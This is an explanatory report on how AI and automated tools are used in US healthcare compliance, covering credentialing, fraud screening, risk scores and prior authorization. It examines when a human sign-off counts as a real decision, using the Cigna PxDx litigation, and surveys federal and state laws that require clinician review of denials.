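# Human oversight and audit trails for AI-assisted decisions in healthcare compliance

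## Where AI enters healthcare compliance work

Healthcare compliance means checking that clinicians, bills and payments meet the rules of whoever pays for care or is responsible for its safety. In the United States, private insurers, hospitals and two large public programs do this work. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes. Software now does much of the reading and sorting. Some of it is artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that learns patterns from past cases instead of following only the rules a programmer wrote.

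Healthcare compliance uses AI mainly to vet clinicians, review bills, and score patients and providers by risk. In each use, software may do anything from fetching a document to deciding the case. A hypothetical example of each shows where software moves from assisting with a decision to making it.

### A surgeon applies to join a network

Before an insurer adds a clinician to its network, the list of clinicians it has contracts with, it checks their licence, training, work history and any past sanctions. This is called credentialing, and hospitals do much the same before they let a surgeon operate.

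*The MSP's Guide to Responsible AI in Healthcare Credentialing* (2026), published by HealthStream, which sells credentialing software, describes tools that pull information from primary sources (such as the board that issued a licence), identify missing or expiring items, and summarize the file for the committee that will vote on it. Suppose the tool finds that the surgeon's malpractice insurance runs out next month and that a sanctions list contains someone with her name. Both findings are flags, which are signals that a case deserves attention and are not binding. A member of staff can ask for the new insurance certificate and compare dates of birth on the sanctions entry. The case ends with the determination, the binding decision the committee makes when it votes to admit or refuse her.

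The summary is harder to classify because it can affect a decision without recommending one. A committee that reads only the summary cannot weigh a lawsuit that the software left out. HealthStream, a vendor, tells its customers to have a qualified professional verify every AI output used in a credentialing decision. This is sensible advice, but it is not evidence of what hospitals do.

Medicare also vets clinicians, on a much larger scale. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the program, had 2,979,803 providers and suppliers on its Medicare rolls in March 2026, according to congressional testimony by its chief operating officer, Kim Brandt. The CMS screening system holds licence, identity and criminal records and identifies ineligible providers.

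### A clinic's billing changes

A physiotherapy clinic that usually bills for 400 sessions a month bills for 1,500 one month. The insurer's software compares the claims with the clinic's own history and with similar clinics, then gives them a risk score, which ranks claims by how likely they are to be improper. The score is above the insurer's threshold for closer review, so the software flags the claims and an analyst opens the file. CMS has a tool of this kind, the Fraud Prevention System, which analyses millions of claims a day. According to HHS, it checks for billing spikes, improbable combinations of services and unusual geographic patterns before payment.

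Some tools go further and propose an outcome. Several insurers described software that issues recommendations for approving claims, according to *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state insurance regulators' organization. A recommendation is a proposed determination, which a person may accept or reject. If the software proposes to deny the clinic's extra 1,100 sessions and the analyst clicks "agree", the analyst has formally made the determination to deny them.

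Suspending the clinic's payments or revoking its right to bill would also be a determination, with more serious consequences. In 2025 CMS suspended $5.7 billion in suspect Medicare payments and revoked the billing rights of 5,586 providers and suppliers. HHS credits the suspensions to analytics, law enforcement and cooperation between agencies, so the total does not measure the software's contribution.

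Some insurers let software fast-track claims that look free of fraud, so the software may be deciding alone to pay them. Anyone who looks for automated decisions only among refusals will miss these approvals.

### A patient's record becomes a score

An insurer's software reads the record of a patient with diabetes. It extracts a lab result that suggests kidney disease, matches the finding to a diagnosis code and calculates a score for the patient's likely needs or costs. The insurer can then use the score for two different purposes.

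AI can affect which patients are offered extra care. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, explains that insurers use algorithms to find patients at higher risk of hospitalization so that case managers can reach them early. A nurse phones the patients whose risk scores are above a threshold and offers some of them a place in a program. A patient just below the threshold gets no call, and nobody reviews his case. The only human decision that affected him was where to set the threshold, perhaps a year earlier.

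AI software can also affect how much insurers are paid. Under risk adjustment, insurers with sicker members receive more, so a new diagnosis code can raise the payment. The software recommends a code, a human coder accepts or rejects it, and the insurer submits the accepted code. The decision becomes binding when the program adjusts the payment, several steps after the lab result that prompted the recommendation.

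### Prior authorization

Prior authorization is an insurer's agreement to cover a treatment, which a clinician seeks before giving it. It is a compliance review because it checks a request against coverage rules, and it belongs with the other three reviews because its use of AI is the best documented. KFF calls this arguably the most visible and contested use of AI by health insurers, and attributes the appeal of automation to the volume of requests and the paperwork each one requires.

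One insurer's answer to the NAIC survey describes how a vendor, Cohere Health, reviews authorization requests. The software turns faxed documents into structured data, groups related passages and extracts clinical details, which go either to a rules-based check or to a clinician. A separate model compares the request with past authorizations that clinicians reviewed and estimates the probability that the treatment is medically necessary. If the probability is above a preset threshold, the request is approved. Several other insurers said that they let vendors automate approvals but never denials, so a person makes every denial. Medicare is testing AI review in selected states through the WISeR program, in which health professionals are to review a case before a refusal becomes final, according to a law firm's briefing, Clark Hill's *CMS's WISeR Initiative* (2026).

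AI is attractive because it is fast and might give reviewers more time for hard cases. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* warns that it could also "supercharge a flawed process", since prior authorization had a record of delays and wrongful denials before AI arrived. Requiring a person to make every denial only partly addresses this concern, because a clinician who receives a request knows that the software declined to approve it, and this may influence the review.

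### Two ways to be wrong

A screen can stop a case it should have passed, or pass one it should have stopped. Suppose an insurer screens 1,000 claims, of which 50 are in truth improper. (The figures are invented.)

| | Claim is truly bad | Claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 40 | 20 false positives |
| Software passes it | 10 false negatives | 930 |

A false positive is a sound case wrongly flagged or refused, and a false negative is a bad case wrongly passed. The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad before any screening, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of bad cases that the software flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%.

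Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Precision also drops when bad claims become rarer, even if the software handles each kind of claim as well as before. Accuracy, the share of all cases handled correctly, is a poor guide. The software's accuracy is 97% in this example, but it would still be 95% if the software never flagged anything.

*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memorandum by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner on the NAIC survey, lists precision and recall among the measures insurers reported using. The meaning of these figures depends on what counts as a "positive". For a model that looks for requests to approve, a positive may be a request that deserves approval. High precision then means that few approvals were mistaken, but it doesn't measure wrongful refusals.

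Different errors harm different people. If the network wrongly rejects the surgeon, she loses income and her patients have to wait or travel, while admitting a dangerous surgeon harms patients' health. A false positive against the clinic can leave an honest business without cash while it gathers records. Undetected fraud costs the insurer or the taxpayer money, and it can also harm patients. Brandt's testimony at HHS gives the example of a patient whose file shows a wheelchair that never arrived, and who then struggles to get one. In prior authorization, a wrongful refusal harms the patient. A wrongful approval usually costs the insurer money, though a needless operation also harms the patient.

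The effect of a wrong risk score depends on how the score is used. In risk adjustment, the insurer is paid too much if the score is too high and too little if it is too low. In care management, a score that is too high wastes a nurse's phone call, while one that is too low leaves a sick patient without help. This has happened with a commercial algorithm described by KFF, which gave Black patients the same scores as White patients who were less sick, because it used past spending as a proxy for need.

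### Who can intervene

CMS has the most direct powers. In Medicare, it screens providers, suspends payments and revokes billing rights. The inspector general of the federal health department investigates and audits the department's programs and can bar providers from federal health programs. The Department of Justice handles prosecution. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a private accreditor, sets standards that health plans must meet to keep their accreditation, including some for credentialing.

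State insurance regulators license insurers and examine their finances and treatment of customers. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* reports that Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania have also given their regulators more direct access to information on denials, to help them overturn denials or enforce state rules. State oversight still has a large gap. Many private employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and federal law usually shields these self-insured plans from state insurance law, as Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules* points out.

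NAIC cannot bind insurers. It drafts model texts that states can choose to adopt, and roughly half have adopted its bulletin on insurers' use of AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. It has also been writing a set of questions for examiners, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which 12 states began to pilot in March 2026, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The life insurers' trade association wanted the supplement to exclude algorithms that make no decisions by themselves. Minutes from NAIC (2026) show that regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions, so examiners can still ask about algorithms that only flag cases.

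The draft that regulators planned to present for adoption in November 2026 pairs questions with requests for documents so that examiners can check management's answers. It also covers whether human reviewers have real authority to reverse the software's decisions, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026).

### How widely insurers use it

The best count of insurers using AI comes from the NAIC survey, which sixteen states conducted with answers due in January 2025. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* still relied on it in May 2026. Of 93 companies, 78 (84%) said they used AI. The survey defined AI broadly enough to include generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique that actuaries used long before anyone called it AI. The respondents were mostly large insurers, and the questions covered major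 medical and student policies but not Medicare or self-insured employers.

The headline also hides how much of the activity was still research. For the 76 companies that sell individual policies, NAIC gives these numbers:

| Task | Using, planning or exploring AI | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Review prior authorization requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Review prior authorization requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
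| Detect claims to refer for possible fraud | 38 | 22 |
| Detect fraud by medical providers | 39 | 27 |
| Fast-track claims that look free of fraud | 29 | 18 |
| Inform risk adjustment methods | 43 | 31 |

Five of the nine companies in the second row were only doing research, but the report's executive summary describes all nine as the 12% of companies that "use AI for denying prior authorizations". Credentialing does not appear because the survey's ten areas of operation did not include it. The closest figure is for contracting with providers, where Humphreys counts 21 companies using, planning or exploring AI.

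Other parts of the survey are inconsistent. In an overview question covering all markets, only 18 companies reported having AI in production for prior authorization, fewer than the 29 in the individual market alone. In the same overview, the row for fraud detection matches the row for utilization management (the wider task of reviewing whether care is necessary) in every cell, which may be a copying error. The detailed answers seem more reliable, but even their counts are probably too low by now, because 16 companies planned to put AI into prior authorization within a year of the survey, and 25 within one to three years.

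Of the 78 users, 43 built their systems in-house with third-party components and 12 relied entirely on a third party. Of 84 companies, 69 said they document the accuracy of their models' outcomes, and the other 15 said they do not. These figures are self-reported, and the states had agreed not to use the companies' answers to judge compliance.

The survey also asked what share of each company's algorithms run with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 said none did. But at least 14 of those had put all their algorithms under "other", and companies' explanations for that answer included not using AI for decisions. Another 21 companies answered 5%. One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether it meant the number of decisions or their impact. The complaint is fair, because a company could truthfully answer 5% even if those algorithms decided most of its claims.

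## What counts as a human decision

Insurers often respond to concerns about automated refusals by saying that a person makes the final decision. This can be true even when a doctor approves a batch of refusals without reading them, and the signature is the same as if the doctor had studied each patient's record for ten minutes.

### Kinds of oversight

Suppose an insurer receives a claim for a $350 blood test. With a human in the loop, a decision to pay or refuse the claim takes effect only after a person has acted on the case. With a human on the loop, the software pays or refuses the claim by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person goes home early, the claim waits until morning in the first arrangement, but the software still decides it in the second. The terms apply to each kind of determination separately, so an insurer that automates approvals but not denials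 has a human in the loop only for denials.

A human in command has authority over the system as a whole, including its purpose, its thresholds and whether to switch it off. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes this as accountability at the governance level. But its example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop. The term is more useful for decisions about the system itself. An executive who adds the blood test to a list of automatic refusals is in command, though she never sees a claim.

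In an after-the-fact appeal, a person reviews the case only after the determination has taken effect, and only if someone complains. Appeals can correct mistakes, but they leave the patient to do the work of contesting the decision.

The hardest arrangement to classify is one in which a person must sign a refusal before it takes effect, but signs regardless of the details of the case. Formally, there is a human in the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize when action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. Badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

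### Five conditions

A review must meet five conditions to count as a decision. To understand the case, the reviewer needs evidence, time and competence. To control the outcome, the reviewer also needs authority to disagree with the AI and protection from punishment for doing so. These conditions are an analytical test, not a legal one, and an outsider can look for signs of each.

| Condition | Sign that it is met | Sign that it is missing |
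|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has the evidence, not only the output | Logs show reviewers opening the patient's record before they act | The screen shows a result and a button, and files stay closed |
| Enough time | Hard cases take longer than easy ones | Dozens of cases close in the same minute |
| Competence | Reviewers' training fits the case, and they can explain the outcome in their own words | One reviewer signs cases in every specialty, with reasons copied from the software |
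| Authority to disagree | A reviewer's rejection takes effect without anyone else's approval | Agreement is final, but disagreement goes to a supervisor |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Pay, quotas and ratings do not depend on which way reviewers decide | Agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form |

None of these signs is conclusive. A reviewer can open a file without reading it, or leave it open while doing something else. Authority also depends partly on attitude. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe it as the independence to challenge a system's outputs and to treat them as the products of a tool, not an infallible expert.

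A company can break the last condition without meaning to. For example, a reviewer might have an eight-hour day and a quota of 80 cases. Each case takes five minutes, which leaves her 80 minutes to spare. Each time she disagrees with the software, she has to fill out a form, which takes ten minutes, so she can disagree at most eight times a day and still meet her quota. If the software is wrong in more than a tenth of her cases, she has to choose between meeting her quota and protecting patients, even though nobody has told her to agree.

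The five conditions make a real decision possible, but reviewers who meet them can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the case needs.

### Cigna's PxDx system

The best-known test case for these conditions is PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system at the US insurer Cigna. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in March 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

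Insurers traditionally had a nurse screen a doubtful claim and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, review it. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than examining it. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna hired to find savings, led a team that listed the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each test or procedure. Software compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis. Cigna paid automatically if they matched and otherwise sent the claim to a medical director, who signed off on denials in batches.

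A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average speed. The average doesn't show how long doctors spent on any particular claim, but it is consistent with a doctor spending a minute on a batch of 50 and then signing it.

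Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said its doctors did not reject claims without examining them. It pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so a denial affects who pays, not whether the patient gets care. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On a fact page about the process, Cigna added that 94% of the claims it covers are paid automatically, that its denials are under 1% of all claims, and that it uses "simple sorting technology" with no algorithms or AI.

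The 94% figure supports Cigna's point about speed, but the dispute is about the claims that did not match. Whether PxDx is AI also matters little here, because a doctor can sign output without reading it just as easily when it comes from a fixed list of codes as when it comes from an AI system. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

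Cigna described the doctors' role most fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. Cigna said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed. It also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

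Former employees said that directors saw no patient records, and Cigna's list does not include them either. On either account, a director could check whether the codes matched the policy but had little way of telling whether the patient needed the test. The accounts conflict on how much time directors spent. If ProPublica's figure is right, they had too little time to read even the coverage policy.

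The other three conditions are harder to judge. The directors were doctors, so they were probably competent to judge many of these cases. Cigna's description implies that they could refuse to approve a denial, but neither side has published an override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. ProPublica found that directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The scorecards gave them a reason to hurry, but ProPublica did not report that Cigna penalized anyone for being slow.

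If the reporting is accurate, the failures on evidence and time are enough to make the sign-off a mere signature. If Cigna's account is accurate, its doctors did make a decision, but only about whether two codes fitted a policy.

### Where the litigation stands

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used its PxDx algorithm to deny the claims. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected the reading that such a plan lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

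The ruling is less of a defeat for Cigna than these passages suggest. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so nobody has yet proved how the doctors worked. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. The two remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and that it violated California's unfair competition law.

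Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, dropped out of the surviving claims because they had no evidence to contradict a Cigna medical officer. The officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none of the three had one. Patients can't easily find out whether a person or a program refused their claim, and in this case the best evidence came from the insurer's files.

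Another plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and its last corporate witness was due to testify in mid-October. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court on October 29 to let them represent all affected patients. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

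### "A licensed person signed, so a person decided"

Cigna's argument about its medical directors is a version of a more general one, which runs as follows:

1. No denial took effect until a licensed doctor signed it.
2. The doctor could have declined to sign.
3. Anyone who gives a necessary signature that they could have withheld has made the determination.
4. So a doctor made each determination.

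Both sides in the Cigna case seem to accept the first premise. The second is true in theory, but in practice a doctor has to know which claims she should decline to sign, and she may not be able to tell from a batch of 50 codes.

The third premise is false as stated. A house sale may need a notary's signature, and the notary can withhold it if the seller's identity papers look wrong, but the notary certifies only one part of the sale and does not decide to sell the house. The premise becomes plausible if it covers only people who sign because of their own assessment of the question at issue. But then a signature alone does not prove that a person decided, because someone still has to show that the assessment took place.

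Defenders of quick sign-off can argue that some questions need very little assessment. If a policy covers a test for three diagnoses and the claim lists a fourth, a doctor can see the mismatch at a glance, and reading the whole file would add nothing. Experts already did the medical thinking when they wrote the policy. Cigna told the court that its policies rest on peer-reviewed evidence and that directors can rely on them. Muney argued that reviewing every denial by hand would require many more doctors and make care more expensive. He has a point about the cost, because reviewing 300,000 denials at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. Cigna also called the process standard in the industry and similar to those CMS has used, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*.

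This is a good argument for automation, but it does little to show that a doctor made the decision. If the mismatch alone determines the outcome, the signature adds nothing, and software has simply applied a rule that people wrote. An insurer could openly defend that arrangement, but it could not also promise its members that a medical director would judge each case.

The defence is also wrong to assume that the mismatch always settles the matter. A diagnosis code is a short label that a clinic attaches to a visit. It can be wrong or incomplete, and it gives little indication of why a doctor ordered a test. When Nick van Terheyden had bone pain, his physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier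 deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

His first appeal shows that a doctor who looks at records can still get a case wrong. But the facts that finally decided his case were in his record, not in the codes. Cigna told the court that its directors can and would reverse denials on appeal if they receive information that establishes medical necessity. If so, the first review sometimes lacks that information. ProPublica found an internal estimate that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would not be appealed.

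The comparison with CMS is also weaker than it sounds. ProPublica notes that Medicare and Medicaid automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims but do not use that system to deny claims on medical grounds. Software can settle whether a form is coded correctly, but medical necessity depends on the patient.

### Three harder cases

PxDx is a fairly easy case if the reported speeds are right. The conditions are harder to apply when a reviewer is conscientious and has plenty of time.

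Suppose first that a doctor sees only the cases that the software recommends refusing. Of 1,000 requests for treatment, the software approves 900 by itself and sends her 100. She reads every record and approves 60. Her 40 refusals are human decisions, but the software's 900 approvals are not, and she can't vouch for them. She also can't see whether the software treats similar cases the same way. If it approves a scan for patients at one hospital and sends her the same request from another, she sees only the second hospital's patients and may conclude that its doctors order too many scans. The insurer could test for this by mixing in some unlabelled requests that the software would have approved and checking whether she handles them the same way.

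A reviewer who relies on a summary written by the system cannot catch a mistake that the summary repeats. Suppose a policy covers back surgery only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The patient had the physiotherapy, but the software missed the notes in a scanned fax. It recommends refusal and writes in its summary that the record contains no physiotherapy. The doctor studies the summary for ten minutes, applies the policy correctly and refuses. She has the time, competence and authority to disagree, and nobody would punish her for it, but she is in effect applying the policy to facts the software determined, and nothing in the summary shows that they are wrong.

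Reviewers can still use summaries, just as doctors have always relied on notes from nurses and junior colleagues. A nurse can also miss a page, but she is unlikely to miss it for the same reason as the software, so her summary gives the doctor some chance of noticing the conflict. A doctor with a machine summary can get part of that protection by checking the original pages for any fact the refusal depends on.

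Finally, consider a reviewer who agrees with the software 99.5% of the time because it is right 99.5% of the time. Critics often treat such a high rate of agreement as proof of rubber-stamping. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and three very different reviewers might handle them like this:

| Reviewer | Recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations caught | Sound recommendations rejected |
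|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 50 at random | 50 | 0.25 on average | 49.75 on average |

If a system is correct 99.5% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error will override 0.5% of its recommendations. A reviewer who overrides 0.5% of them at random has the same rate, and the rate for one who always agrees is only half a percentage point lower. The override rate is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone is deciding. A better test is whether the reviewer would have disagreed if the recommendation had been wrong, which a company can check by planting cases with known errors in the queue. The company also needs to measure the system's accuracy independently of the reviewers' agreement, since a reviewer who always agrees would make any system look perfect.

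Even a reviewer who passes this test may not reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose she catches 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations but also rejects 1% of the sound ones, about 100 cases. That leaves about 105 errors, whereas the software alone would have made 50. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight is that the person and the system together should do better than either would alone. She falls short of that standard on a simple count of errors, but the errors have different consequences. If every recommendation was to refuse payment, her review spares 45 patients a wrongful refusal, and the insurer pays about 100 claims that it did not owe.

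## When the law requires a person to decide

Most US laws on AI in coverage decisions require a clinician to act before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds. They rarely require a person for other decisions, and they differ on how much work the clinician must do. Under European data protection law, the requirement depends instead on how seriously a decision affects someone, so it covers some decisions that US law lets software make alone.

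### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits in place of the government's own coverage. A federal rule, 42 CFR 422.566, requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a plan's decision before it refuses a service wholly or partly for lack of medical necessity, but not before it approves one. According to the text on FindLaw, the reviewer must have a current, unrestricted licence and enough expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

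Another rule, 42 CFR 422.101, covers what the plan must consider in every medical-necessity determination, including approvals. eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the government's online copy of the rule, lists Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Software that approves a scan only because similar patients usually needed one therefore seems to break the rule, even though no person has to review the approval.

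*Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (CMS, 2024) explains how these rules apply to software. Plans may use algorithms to help with coverage determinations, but they remain responsible for following the rules. Suppose a patient leaves the hospital for a nursing facility, and software predicts that she will need 14 days there. The plan cannot stop paying on day 14 based on the prediction alone. It has to reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care, and if she uses the fast-track appeal, it has to prove that its decision was correct. A plan also cannot use an algorithm alone to refuse a hospital admission.

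CMS had heard that some plans tried to avoid these rules by reviewing hospital claims after treatment, refusing to pay, and calling this a "payment" review that involved no judgment of medical necessity. CMS disagreed. If a plan refuses to pay because it considers the care unnecessary, a clinician must review the refusal first, whatever the plan calls it. The clinician-review rule does not cover refusals for other reasons, such as a missing prior authorization.

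A plan that breaks the rules risks a warning letter, a corrective action plan, a fine or a ban on enrolling new members. CMS planned 2024 audits of plans serving about 88% of Medicare Advantage members, with physicians rechecking denied requests. These checks could not detect wrongful approvals. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an industry overview, reports that CMS declined to add further AI safeguards in its rule for 2026.

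The rule for Medicaid plans run by private insurers is worded more strictly than the Medicare Advantage rule. According to eCFR, an individual with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny a request or authorize less than the provider asked for, whereas the Medicare Advantage rule only requires a clinician to review the decision. Rules that aren't about software also focus on denials. For example, Medicare uses outside organizations to review the quality and necessity of care. Before a physician at one of these organizations initially denies a non-physician practitioner's services, the physician must consult a peer of that practitioner, according to eCFR.

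### State laws

State laws generally apply to commercial insurers and Medicaid plans, but not to Medicare Advantage or most self-insured employers. California's SB 1120 took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. It lets ordinary health plan staff approve a request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can deny or modify one on medical grounds (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024).

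That clinician must review and consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. When the plan writes to a doctor to refuse a request, the letter must give the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. The regulator can impose a penalty for each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

California also forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds that are even partly medical. The word "delay" is hard to apply. If software approves easy requests in seconds and sends the rest to a clinician who takes three days, it has arguably delayed the rest. But the law clearly expects clinicians to handle those requests and gives them up to five business days for ordinary cases.

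The wording of Texas's SB 815 is stricter. It forbids companies that review coverage requests to use an automated decision system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", and it defines such systems to include algorithms that only suggest or recommend an outcome. It is unclear whether a doctor may still accept a recommended refusal. The definition suggests not, because a system that recommends a refusal plays some part in it. However, legislators dropped language from an earlier version that explicitly banned using software to suggest, recommend or assist in a refusal. This makes it easier for an insurer to argue that recommendations are legal as long as a doctor decides. The law applies from January 1, 2026, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. The state's insurance commissioner can inspect a company's use of these systems at any time, though the new section sets no penalty of its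 own.

Arizona's legislators also changed their approach after an early draft of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) banned the use of AI to deny claims. The claims section that passed doesn't mention AI. It requires a medical director to individually review each denial on medical grounds, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This applies to prior authorization as well as claims, and it took effect on July 1, 2026, according to the Arizona House of Representatives. The new wording has the advantage of covering more than AI. Cigna's argument that PxDx is not AI would not help it under Arizona's law, because a fixed list of codes is also "any other source".

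Arizona has separately stopped requiring medical directors to sign written denials of prior authorization. Insurers must still keep an internal record of which director was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

Nebraska forbids insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds based solely on AI output, and Maryland requires AI tools to take into account the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). More states passed similar laws in 2026. The table draws on RISE and on a law firm's review, *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (National Law Review, 2026). Downcoding means paying a claim under a lower-paying billing code than the one the clinic submitted.

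| State | Determination covered | Human role | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Denying prior authorization on medical grounds | A licensed clinician considers the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | June 11, 2026 |
| Iowa | Denying or downgrading prior authorization on medical grounds | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides, and AI cannot be the sole basis | July 1, 2026 |
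| Indiana | Downcoding a claim | A person reviews it first | July 1, 2026 |
| Alabama | Coverage determinations | AI cannot decide alone | October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado | Denying care on medical grounds | A qualified professional reviews the denial before it goes out | January 1, 2027 |
| Georgia | Adverse determinations | A clinical peer takes part, and AI cannot supersede that peer's judgment | January 1, 2027 |
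| Utah | Refusing prior authorization on medical grounds | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgment | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Downcoding a claim | A person checks it against current billing guidelines | January 1, 2028 |

Unlike the laws that focus on denials, Alabama's may also cover approvals. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) describes it as stopping AI from making coverage decisions alone, though the statute may be narrower than that summary. The Illinois and Indiana laws extend human review to payments, but accounts of Indiana's law differ on who must do the review. RISE describes the reviewer as a health care professional, while Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* describes a human employee or contractor who reviews the patient's medical record. If Mondaq is right,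 the reviewer doesn't need clinical training.

### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but he has not displaced these laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some of those laws as pre-empted (overridden by federal law). Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, as *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

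The White House also gave Congress a framework for such a law in March 2026. The framework would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). This might leave the core of the health insurance laws intact. An unlicensed clerk in California cannot refuse care on medical grounds, so barring software from doing so does not restrict something that would be lawful without AI. Duties that apply only to AI, such as telling patients about its use, are at greater risk of being overridden.

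The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would limit the new obligations that states can place on AI developers but preserve state rules for companies that deploy or use AI, so an insurer that buys a review tool would still have to follow state law. Many insurers build at least part of their own software, though, and might argue that they are developers too. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and one of the bill's sponsors now wants to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

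### Testing "not the sole basis"

Suppose an insurer covers heart scans for patients with chest pain. Software finds no mention of chest pain in a patient's record and recommends denying her request for a scan. A licensed reviewer sees only the recommendation and clicks "agree" two seconds later. Nebraska and Iowa forbid insurers from using AI as the sole basis for such a denial. Has the insurer broken the law?

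Whether the AI was the sole basis for the refusal should depend on what reasons support the refusal. The insurer can argue that the refusal also needed the reviewer's agreement, but if that were enough, any signature would satisfy the law, and the words "sole basis" would prohibit only refusals that nobody signs. Without the software's output, this reviewer has no reason to refuse, so the AI is the sole basis and the insurer has broken the law. Judge Drozd used similar reasoning in the Cigna case, though he was interpreting the terms of a health plan and not one of these statutes.

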